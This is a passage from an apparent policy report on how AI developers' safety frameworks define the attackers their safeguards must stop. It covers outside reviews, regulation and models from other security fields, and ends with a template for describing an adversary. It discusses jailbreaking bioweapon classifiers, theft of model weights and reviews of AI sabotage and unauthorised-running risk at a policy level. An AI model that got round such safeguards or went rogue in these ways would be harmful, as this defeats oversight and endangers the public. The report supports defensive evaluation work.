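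The company promises in its written policy that new classifiers will match the first Constitutional Classifiers, but they could do so and still fall short of the standard Amodei had in mind.

Johnson reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models, so some outsiders may soon know more about how well its safeguards hold. They could ask which attacker the classifiers failed to stop, or choose an attacker themselves and measure how long the improved classifiers hold out against that attacker.

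## What can outside reviewers and regulators check today?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside check, neither of which requires the reviewer to establish who the attacker is. External reviewers comment on the company's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures.

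### Checking the argument and the procedure

External reviewers receive a Risk Report that Anthropic has redacted only where necessary for legal reasons. They assess whether it contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and whether they disagree with its main claims. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

Each Risk Report must set out the threats Anthropic has considered and discuss whether the company believes it meets its recommended standards. This gives reviewers a good opportunity to ask what "well-resourced" means, but the policy doesn't require anyone to.

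Anthropic must commission a full external review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a well-resourced team design a new pathogen would not trigger this review unless it also crossed that threshold.

A report counts as significantly redacted if the cuts prevent readers of the public version from meaningfully judging whether they agree with its conclusions. This sensibly saves reviewers' time, because the public can examine a nearly complete report for itself. But an attacker label that Anthropic has never defined is not a redaction, so a report that uses "well-resourced" without explanation in both its private and public versions would still count as complete.

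Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an external review of any Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic can also invite reviewers voluntarily, and has done so several times.

The yearly check is narrower. Anthropic specifies that it will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The third-party reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time, disclosed its redactions and showed the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, but would not judge whether a persistent attacker could get past the classifiers.

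Procedural checks can still find breaches when the policy is specific. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The delay probably didn't affect safety, but the company could identify it because the policy set a numerical deadline. Even so, Anthropic said the interval was ambiguously defined and clarified it in the next version.

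### What reviewers have examined so far

METR has published most of the outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments, and these have focused on what AI models might do rather than on people who might misuse or steal them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March of that year.

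Two months later, METR published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the argument in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Its agreement relied substantially on other evidence, such as METR's own tests.

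Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49 per cent.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that such conversations could push employees towards answers that implied less risk, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. It also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic was wrong to report that none of the participants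 thought the model met the threshold.

The survey is some of the best available evidence that informed readers can disagree about a term left open to interpretation. The respondents worked at the company that wrote the threshold, and the term described an ordinary job there, yet some of them apparently misread the threshold. Outsiders would probably find it at least as hard to agree on what counts as a "well-resourced threat actor", since few of them have ever met one. The survey doesn't show how often outsiders would disagree, because Anthropic did not say how many of the five respondents had misread the threshold and how many had changed their minds.

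METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, where most of the attacker labels matter, and noted that it lacked the relevant expertise. SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, had access to non-public data when it reported on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. A reviewer with that expertise and access is well placed to ask which team of attackers Anthropic had in mind and whether Anthropic's testers resembled that team.

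Reviewers have also become more independent. For the February report, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, but it did not veto or redact anything. For the August report, Anthropic could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether there were redactions and whether they affected the findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

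METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the exercise gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had. But it too concerned the developers' internal use of AI, including the possibility that models could run without permission, and did not audit whether safeguards stop human attackers.

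Outside scrutiny can lead a company to clarify its terms. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when more questions came up in discussion. It explained that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's attacker labels have not had the same public attention and could benefit from it.

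### How outside groups grade the frameworks

Anyone can grade a public framework, while reviewers who work from private material can cover only a few companies. Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the research group SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

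Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

Two of the four parts of the score relate most directly to attackers. The median was 16 per cent for identifying risks, which includes modelling how a threat leads to harm, and 21 per cent for treating risks, which covers safeguards against misuse and theft.

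Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because the thresholds often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The same criticism applies to "well-resourced", although it describes attackers rather than the harm or the remaining risk.

The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. The researchers also warn that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could therefore get some credit for promising to model threats even if it doesn't define the attackers.

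The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, covers companies' general safety practices as well as their frameworks. Outside experts assign letter grades, and no company earned more than a C+ overall in either of the 2025 editions. The institute also compared the frameworks of eight developers with the European Union's code of practice and found no published framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

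In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic's 2025 security standard with "clearly defined threat actors within scope and out of scope". It was more critical of the matching standard for misuse, which it said had no numerical thresholds or measurable performance criteria.

Both judgements are reasonable, but the first is too generous, since Habryka and two Anthropic employees could not agree on whether a cloud provider's staff counted as insiders. Reviewers can see from reading a list that it covers the obvious groups, but finding the gaps usually requires applying it to a difficult case. Graders could do this by choosing ten borderline attackers and asking two people to sort them independently.

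The institute's comparison also includes xAI, which set a numerical limit without describing an attacker. Its framework aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, a figure that someone with the questions could easily check. But the Future of Life Institute pointed out that xAI had not tied the limit to any threat scenario or safeguard. A model could meet the limit when asked the questions plainly and still answer most of them after a jailbreak.

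### What European regulators can ask for

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Because of these laws, some regulators can now demand information that a company would not have to give an outside researcher.

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a description of the attacker. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 6.1 requires signatories to set a security goal that "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute.

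A regulator could use this measure to reject a framework that promises strong security but doesn't mention attackers. It is less clear whether the regulator could reject a framework that describes attackers only as "well-resourced non-state actors", because that phrase names a group without limiting its strength. The word "specifies" suggests something more precise than a label, but it doesn't clearly require stating the attackers' budget or how many hours they have.

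Measure 6.1 also applies only to security. In the institute's summary, the measure on safety mitigations requires them to be "appropriate" and to keep risks acceptable, but it does not require companies to specify who might misuse the model. A company could therefore describe in detail who might steal its model's weights while saying very little about who might jailbreak the model.

OpenAI's case shows that the public and a regulator can check different things. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of a fuller document that the code requires. In the security section, OpenAI promises measures "to meet the goals described above", but the text above gives only the general aim of protecting weights and other assets from unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise, and names no outside attacker.

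OpenAI may specify which attackers it defends against in the full document. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office, so its officials can check. The public can't tell whether OpenAI has met Measure 6.1, and the omission from the summary isn't evidence that it hasn't.

### When would a claim of compliance be false?

California's Senate Bill 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. Stelling and colleagues report that fines can reach $1 million per violation of a framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

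Suppose a developer announces, "Our safeguards withstand persistent attackers, as our framework requires," but the framework doesn't define "persistent". The strength of the attorney general's case would depend on what investigators found. The findings below are invented, and a court might see them differently.

| What investigators find | Is the statement false or misleading? |
|---|---|
| The developer knew that anyone could copy a jailbreak from a website and use it within ten minutes | Almost certainly false, because a persistent attacker could do the same |
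| A tester succeeded after 150 hours, and the developer has no written definition | Hard to prove, because "persistent" could reasonably mean less than 150 hours |
| A tester succeeded after 150 hours, and an internal document defines persistent attackers as people who spend up to 200 | Probably false by the developer's own definition |
| Testers failed for 20 hours and then stopped, and the developer privately chose 20 hours as its definition | Perhaps literally true, but arguably misleading |

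An undefined term therefore doesn't protect a developer from every claim. Some failures are so basic that they contradict any sensible meaning of the term, and a statement can mislead people even if the developer can find a meaning that makes it true. But many serious cases would be less clear-cut, and the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would matter most in those cases.

The second and third cases also give developers an incentive to leave attacker terms undefined. The tester's result is the same in both, but the developer that wrote a definition is easier to prove wrong, so a cautious lawyer might advise against writing one. However, a dated definition would help the developer if an attacker succeeded only after 2,000 hours.

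The attorney general could avoid having to decide what "persistent" meant by focusing on facts that don't depend on the label. For example, the developer might also have claimed to have run 3,000 hours of tests when its records showed 300. Regulators may find such cases easier to win, even when the misleading claim about attackers matters more to the public.

#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

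A similar problem of interpretation arose in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI treated the model as having reached its "High" threshold for cyber capability. The group argued that the *Preparedness Framework* therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place.

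OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous. It said it had intended those safeguards to apply only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and it did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It maintained that it had complied with the law.

The dispute was about when the safeguards applied, not which attackers they had to stop. Still, the two sides could agree on the model's cyber rating but disagree on whether OpenAI had broken its promise. If a developer can defend itself by explaining what it meant by a threshold, it can do the same with "sophisticated" or "persistent". A court would have to decide whether the explanation was a reasonable reading of the text.

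OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument by writing the autonomy condition into the relevant threshold before the release. Critics might still have called it too weak, but they could not have disputed that it existed.

### Would deeper audits solve the problem?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. The intermediate levels would give auditors progressively more access and stronger evidence. At the highest level, auditors verify a developer's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them.

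These levels would help with an important weakness of current checks: outsiders see only what the developer shows them. They would help less with undefined attacker terms. An auditor at the highest level could read every access log and replay every jailbreak, but would still need a standard for deciding whether an attacker was "well-resourced".

Several questions raised by current frameworks fail for want of different things.

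| Question | What an outsider lacks |
|---|---|
| Were the weapons classifiers running for every user who should have had them? | Access |
| Did Anthropic's automated red-teaming find more than its bug bounty hunters did? | Access |
| Is a cloud provider's technician an "insider" under Anthropic's 2025 standard? | Definition |
| Does a brewer count as a "novice" under OpenAI's framework? | Definition |
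| Can "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" reliably jailbreak a Claude model? | Both |

In a clear example of the first problem, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. The public learned of this because the company disclosed it. A filter that is off can't stop any attacker, so an auditor with access to the system's records could have found the gap without knowing anything about the attackers.

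The red-teaming question comes from Anthropic's safety roadmap, which set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the company's bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared the method with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026, and marked the goal as completed on October 6. It had said in advance that it would judge success through a report comparing the two sets of findings. An outsider with both sets could check that judgement, although the phrase "more substantial in aggregate" leaves some room for argument about how to weigh many small findings against one serious one.

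If OpenAI has never considered whether a brewer is a novice, giving reviewers more access would not settle the question. Access would help if the company had an unpublished definition. A developer could share its attacker descriptions with reviewers without publishing them. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic kept a list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that concerned it and, according to the Future of Life Institute, shared it only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum.

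Outside testers can check some well-defined claims with little special access. If a developer claimed that one person with an ordinary paid account would need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, independent testers could buy accounts and try. They would need a published rule for what counts as success and the developer's agreement not to ban them. To test a claim about the theft of model weights, they would need permission to attack the company's systems, even if the claim defined the attacker precisely.

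To answer the last question in the table, the developer and auditor would first have to agree on an attacking team's skills, budget and time. They would then arrange access for people who fit that description to attempt an attack.

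## How do other fields define the attacker a defence must stop?

People who certify safes, smartcards and nuclear power plants also have to decide how strong an attacker a defence must withstand. Some of their methods describe the attacker, one scores each successful attack, and one lists the attacker's tools and sets a time limit.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

The method closest to AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which divides attempts to steal a model's weights into five classes of operational capacity (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full.

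| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure. Insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
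| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Each row describes the upper limit of a class, because RAND defined a class as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one it describes. An attacker between two limits belongs to the higher class. For example, three hackers with $100,000 and two months are stronger than OC2 but weaker than the OC3 limit, so they count as OC3. RAND also specified that the title of a class is only an example and that the definition overrides it. Two amateurs who run a small online fraud with $500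 therefore belong in OC1, even if the police would call them a cybercrime syndicate.

The classes are harder to apply to attackers whose resources fit different classes. A lone expert with $5 million has the headcount of OC2 and the budget of OC4, so two reviewers could reasonably assign this person to different classes. RAND acknowledged that combining funding, skill, staff and access into a single scale was a simplification.

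The budgets can also mislead because they cover only what the attacker spends on one operation. RAND pointed out that a state that already has tools and access can mount another attack for much less than it spent acquiring them. An auditor who hired 100 hackers and gave them $10 million would therefore simulate an attacker much weaker than OC4.

Each class has a matching security level (SL), so SL1 is the protection a system needs against OC1. To work out what each level should contain, the researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. With the experts' help, they scored each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class. They generally put a measure against a method into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for a stronger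 class, so a company worried only about criminals can ignore them.

The levels are less exact about how often the defence must succeed. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the relevant attacks, or most of them, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. RAND gave no probabilities, so two auditors could agree on the attacker and still disagree about whether the defence is good enough.

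RAND warns that its lists of measures are not a compliance regime, because systems differ, experts disagree and the field keeps changing. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed particularly about side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. An auditor can therefore use the classes to determine which attacker a company has promised to stop, but adopting every listed measure doesn't show that the attacker would fail.

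### From levels to a standard

Two groups have since built on RAND's levels. One of them, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, kept the five attacker classes and applied them to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. An employee can give away such an insight in a short conversation, so the group added measures such as dividing research into compartments. They suggest a company might reasonably choose security level 4 (SL4) for its weights and SL2 for its insights. A company that says it has reached SL4 should therefore specify whether it means for its weights, its insights or both.

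In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began turning RAND's highest level, SL5, into a formal standard. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft keeps RAND's attacker of 1,000 people with up to $1 billion, but it covers sabotage as well as theft, and protects research and software as well as weights.

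The draft adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls that many organisations already use. An auditor could check several of them directly:

- The network that holds the most sensitive models has no connection to outside networks.
- Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.
- A physical limit on bandwidth stops anyone from copying the weights out quickly.
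- People who enter the most sensitive areas unescorted have the highest internal clearance, and nobody works there alone.

OC5 defines the attacker quite precisely, but no auditor could check the whole claim by experiment, because nobody can hire 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. The case for SL5 therefore has to rest on reasoning about the controls, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge its weak points. They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a skilled adversary has poisoned.

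### Scoring the attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Under its evaluation manual, also published as ISO/IEC 18045, evaluators work out the "attack potential" that an attack requires. The 2022 edition includes a points table with five factors (Common Criteria, 2022). The right-hand columns apply the table to an invented attack on a network device.

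| Factor | Range of points | Invented attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Six weeks | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to only a few individuals) | Public information | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | Three weeks with the device | 4 |
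| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several bespoke types) | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **21** |

A second table converts the total into a rating. A score of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The invented attack therefore requires High attack potential.

The rating decides whether the product passes. A developer that chooses the top level of vulnerability analysis promises that the product resists attackers with High potential, so the product fails if an attack rated at 21 points works. It could still pass one level down, where it only has to resist attackers with Moderate potential. If the expert had needed a month instead of six weeks, the attack would have scored 18 and the product would have failed at the lower level too.

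The points table existed before the test and anyone can add up the score, so the developer can't dismiss a successful attacker as too strong to count, as it could if the attacker were defined only by a word like "persistent". Evaluators must also report weaknesses that only an attacker beyond High could exploit. These weaknesses don't make the product fail, but its developer can't ignore them.

A pass still depends on how well the evaluators searched. Under the scheme, evaluators are expected to search more systematically at the higher levels, and to record their tests in enough detail that another evaluator could repeat them and get an equivalent result. Repeating a known test is easier than finding the same weakness independently, and according to the manual, some discoveries depend on an evaluator's experience.

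Scoring involves judgement too. The manual says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Evaluators may also choose intermediate values for borderline cases.

The manual's worked example shows how scores can vary. The product lets users choose a pass number of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers without repeated digits, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. An attacker can try 60 an hour without locking the terminal. On average, the attacker must try half of the numbers, or 2,513, which takes about 42 hours.

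The manual gives this attack 1 point because it takes more than a day but less than a week. But it also describes access to the terminal as "easy", which is worth another point in the table and would bring the total to 2. An evaluator could argue for 5, because "easy" means access for less than a day and the attack needs 42 hours. The manual then calls the attack too simple to count as Basic, although Basic starts at 0 in the table. The result for the pass number is the same in each case, because all these scores are well inside the lowest band. At the line between 19 and 20, a one-point disagreement would decide whether a product passed.

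Common Criteria also considered scoring the attacker's motivation but left it out of the table. The manual's reasons are that the likelihood of an attack is hard to derive from motivation, except at the extremes, and that the value of what the attacker wants is subjective. A developer can take motivation into account when choosing which level to aim for.

#### Finding an attack and repeating it

Smartcard evaluators use a modified version of the table. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) separates identification (working out an attack for the first time) from exploitation (using it again on another card). The two can differ greatly in difficulty, for example once somebody has published a script online. Evaluators score both phases and add the points.

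GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, compared the smartcard scale with the general one. On the smartcard scale, an attack that took experts in several fields more than four months to find would score 13 points for identification, counting only time and expertise. If a layman could then repeat it in less than a day, exploitation would add 3 points.

The total of 16 fairly measures what the first attacker had to do, but a bank can learn very little from it about the danger from the ten-thousandth attacker, who only needs the script. GlobalPlatform raised this problem for connected devices, calling the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and noting that remote attacks are of much greater interest than physical ones. It also said that connected devices often receive regular patches, while smartcards often can't be patched.

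Chat services resemble connected devices in both respects, so testers should report the two scores separately. A combined score could hide the fact that an attack that is hard to discover takes almost no effort to copy.

### A public outline and a secret description

Security at American nuclear plants must be able to defeat an attacking force called a "design basis threat". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has included such threats in its regulations since 1979. It calls them a "general description" of possible adversaries and revises them as the danger changes.

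Anyone can read the outline in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The attackers are well trained, including in military skills, and "willing to kill or be killed". They carry suitable weapons, including automatic ones, and know which equipment they need to reach. They may come as one group or several, through more than one entrance. Someone inside the plant may give them information or actively help, for example by disabling alarms.

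These details rule out some easy tests, because a plant can't assume that intruders will surrender or that every employee is loyal. But the outline doesn't state the number of attackers, and guards who could stop four might well lose to twelve. The NRC puts the more detailed characteristics in documents that it shares only with plant operators and others authorised to see them.

The commission also tests plants against the description. In force-on-force inspections, normally held at least once every three years, a mock attacking team tries to reach important equipment while the plant's guards try to stop it. The inspectors know the full threat, so they can judge whether the mock attackers are strong enough. An outsider who hears that a plant passed doesn't know what attacker it was tested against, but does know that the regulator, not the plant, chose that attacker.

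AI developers' unpublished threat models lack that second safeguard. A company that keeps its definition of a "sophisticated attacker" confidential has usually written the definition itself and may be the only one to have tested against it. Secrecy is easier to accept when an independent party defines the attacker and observes the tests.

Secrecy has a drawback even in the nuclear case, because readers who can't see the current attacker numbers can't judge whether plants are protected well enough. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it is well known that the threat in the 1990s was a team of three people with one passive insider, who could supply information but not join the assault. The trade magazine judged that plants were better protected against ground attack than before September 2001, but that it wasn't clear whether the protection was good enough.

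The NRC is more open about what it leaves out. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the commission's updated definition of the threat covered attacks by land, by water and over the internet, but not from the air. People who think that plants should withstand an aircraft therefore know which decision to challenge. The commission could publish this exclusion without helping an attacker plan, and most AI developers could safely publish theirs too.

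The rule is vaguer about how well the defence must work. The NRC requires plants to defend against the threat with "high assurance", but in the outline it doesn't say what probability that means.

Revision is also slow. The commission proposed the last major change in November 2005, invited public comment, and finished in 2007. A similar delay would be awkward for AI developers, who release new models every few months.

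### Tools and minutes

Safe ratings specify the tools and duration of an attack without describing the burglar. UL, an American testing company, gives a TL-15 rating to a safe whose door withstands 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools, picking tools, portable electric tools and similar equipment. For a TL-30 rating, the safe must withstand 30 minutes of attack with a somewhat longer list of tools that includes power saws. Higher ratings add cutting torches and then explosives.

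The minutes are net working time, so the clock runs only while the testers are attacking the safe. The testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of a specified size. Two laboratories that use the same tools, clock and rule for success should get similar results if their testers are about equally skilled.

The rating still depends on the skill of the people UL employs. A clumsy burglar would take longer than 15 minutes, and an exceptional one might be quicker. The buyer needs to know how long an alarm company or the police would take to arrive, but doesn't have to decide whether local burglars are "determined". A 30-minute safe is a good choice if help arrives in ten minutes, but not if nobody checks the building until Monday.

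Working time is a less reliable measure for jailbreaks because people can share them. A burglar who learns to open a TL-30 safe still needs time to drill the next one, whereas a copied jailbreak may work in seconds on every account.

### The same adjectives in a formal standard

A formal standard doesn't necessarily define the attacker any better than a company's framework does. The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run factories, power stations and waterworks. Its security levels are separate from RAND's, although both are abbreviated SL.

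| IEC level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial systems | High |

Levels 3 and 4 describe attackers with the same means and skills, and differ only in the adjectives for resources and motivation. The definitions give no budget, headcount or time to separate "moderate" resources from "extended" ones, so two engineers could agree on every fact about a criminal gang and still place it at different levels. The reasons Common Criteria gives for not scoring motivation also apply here, since an engineer at a waterworks has no obvious way to measure how much an unknown attacker wants to get in.

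The standard remains useful because each level comes with technical requirements. At level 3, for example, users logging in over an untrusted network need multifactor authentication, and at level 4 they need it on every network. An auditor can check this without judging an attacker's resources. RAND reasonably includes the series among frameworks that may favour clarity and concreteness over flexibility, but the concreteness is in the controls. An operator deciding which level it needs must still rely only on the adjectives that describe the attacker.

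OpenAI's reliance on security certificates leaves the same gap, since an auditor can confirm them without learning which attackers the controls would stop.

### Which parts carry over to AI safeguards?

The methods have different strengths, and none of them suits AI safeguards without changes.

| Method | Would two testers agree? | Cost of testing | What stays secret | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
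| RAND classes | Usually on the class, less often on whether the defence holds | Low for OC1, impossible in full for OC5 | Details of the company's defences | Quickly, as software replaces skilled people |
| Common Criteria | Usually, except near the boundaries | Skilled evaluators for each product | Details of working attacks | Needs revised points for new technology |
| Design basis threat | Probably, if they can see the full description | High, with live exercises | Detailed adversary characteristics | Slowly, through formal revisions |
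| Safe ratings | Usually | Low, apart from the damaged safe | Very little | When better tools reach burglars |
| IEC 62443 levels | On the controls, but not on the attacker | Moderate | Details of the plant's defences | The words stay the same while their meaning drifts |

The points in the Common Criteria table don't fit a chat service. Suppose one expert with an ordinary account and a laptop finds a universal jailbreak in two weeks. The attack scores 2 for time, 6 for expertise, and 0 for public information, unlimited access and standard equipment, for a total of 8, which is rated Basic. If the expert needed six months, the score would still be only 23, and the safeguard would reach Beyond High only if the attack took longer than six months.

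Nearly all the variation comes from time, because most people can access a chat service and need no special equipment. The table also omits factors that matter for jailbreaks, such as how many accounts the attacker uses and how many people share the work. AI evaluators could still fix the points in advance and score whatever attack succeeds, but they would need different factors and bands. Specialists in other products have already adapted the approach. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, adapts it to one class of hardware.

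For weight theft, RAND's classes are the obvious starting point, since RAND designed them for that purpose and several developers already refer to its levels. They are less suited to misuse because, as Google's weapons threshold showed, they measure the ability to break into an organisation rather than to make a weapon.

Ageing is a bigger problem for AI than for safes. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an earlier study in which people struggled with hacking challenges even with AI assistance, and almost never solved the harder ones. When the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, it solved each in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total.

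Those challenges were exercises, and a real company is harder to attack. But the result shows that an attacker defined by a fixed budget can become much stronger over time. An OC1 amateur with $1,000 could have paid for the whole set of challenges 50 times over. A safeguard that withstood such a person in 2024 may not withstand someone who fits the same definition today.

Ratings for safes suggest a partial remedy, because they name the tools. If a developer specified which AI models its testers could use, readers would know when the test had gone out of date. A claim about an amateur with $1,000 and the best public models of March 2026 would need a new test once better models came out, however "amateur" was defined.

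## What would a well-specified adversary description contain, and what would it cost to publish one?

No method from another field fits a chat service unchanged, so an AI developer would have to write its own adversary description. The UK AI Security Institute suggests starting with a rule for users and turning it into a requirement for safeguards. For example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with a model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template of questions to help developers through the later steps. But "users" covers everyone from a teenager to an intelligence agency, so the developer still has to specify which attackers the safeguards must stop.

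Some kinds of safety case need a fuller description of the attacker than others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. In a control case, the developer argues that safeguards keep people from getting dangerous help the model could give. A control case needs the fuller description because the developer has to find testers who can stand in for the attacker.

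### Fourteen fields

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a chat service's safeguards will stop a "persistent, low-resourced actor" from getting help with biological weapons. The table replaces that phrase with a full description. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Detailed help, over several weeks, with making a known biological agent | Testers count any mildly risky answer as a break |
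| Starting access | Ordinary paid accounts, no inside help, no exemption for vetted researchers | A tester uses a privileged account that few attackers could get |
| Skill | At most two weeks of hands-on laboratory work in total, and no paid work in breaking AI safeguards | Readers take an expert's result for a beginner's |
| Headcount | One person, who may buy from strangers but has no partner | Ten people share the work and the developer counts them as one attacker |
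| Money | $2,000, including accounts, bought jailbreaks and AI usage | Testers ignore black markets because they have no budget |
| Time | 200 hours spent on the safeguards, within 12 weeks | One auditor assumes a weekend and another a year |
| Accounts and attempts | Up to ten accounts, five hours lost per ban, no limit on messages | Testers with accounts that nobody can ban look too strong |
| Knowledge of the defences | Everything public, including the developer's own reports | Testers know less than attackers will after launch |
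| Tools | Any software or AI model available to the public on December 1, 2026 | Safeguards pass a test by hand that software would defeat |
| Number of attackers | 20 a year | A small chance for each attacker hides a large chance for all of them |
| Success | Answers at least 80 per cent as helpful as an unguarded model's, on 16 of 20 unseen questions | The developer decides afterwards that a successful attack was incomplete |
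| Required confidence | 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10 such attackers would succeed | A handful of failed attempts counts as proof |
| Exclusions | Insiders, thieves of the weights, and anyone over a limit above | Readers think the promise covers everybody |
| Rules for change | Dated versions, which apply only to tests that have not begun | The developer moves the bar after a bad result |

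"Persistent" corresponds to the entries on time and accounts, and "low-resourced" to those on money and headcount. The other ten entries have no counterpart in the original phrase.

The skill entry has two parts because making a weapon and getting past a classifier are different skills. An attacker who knows biology well may be bad at jailbreaking, and vice versa.

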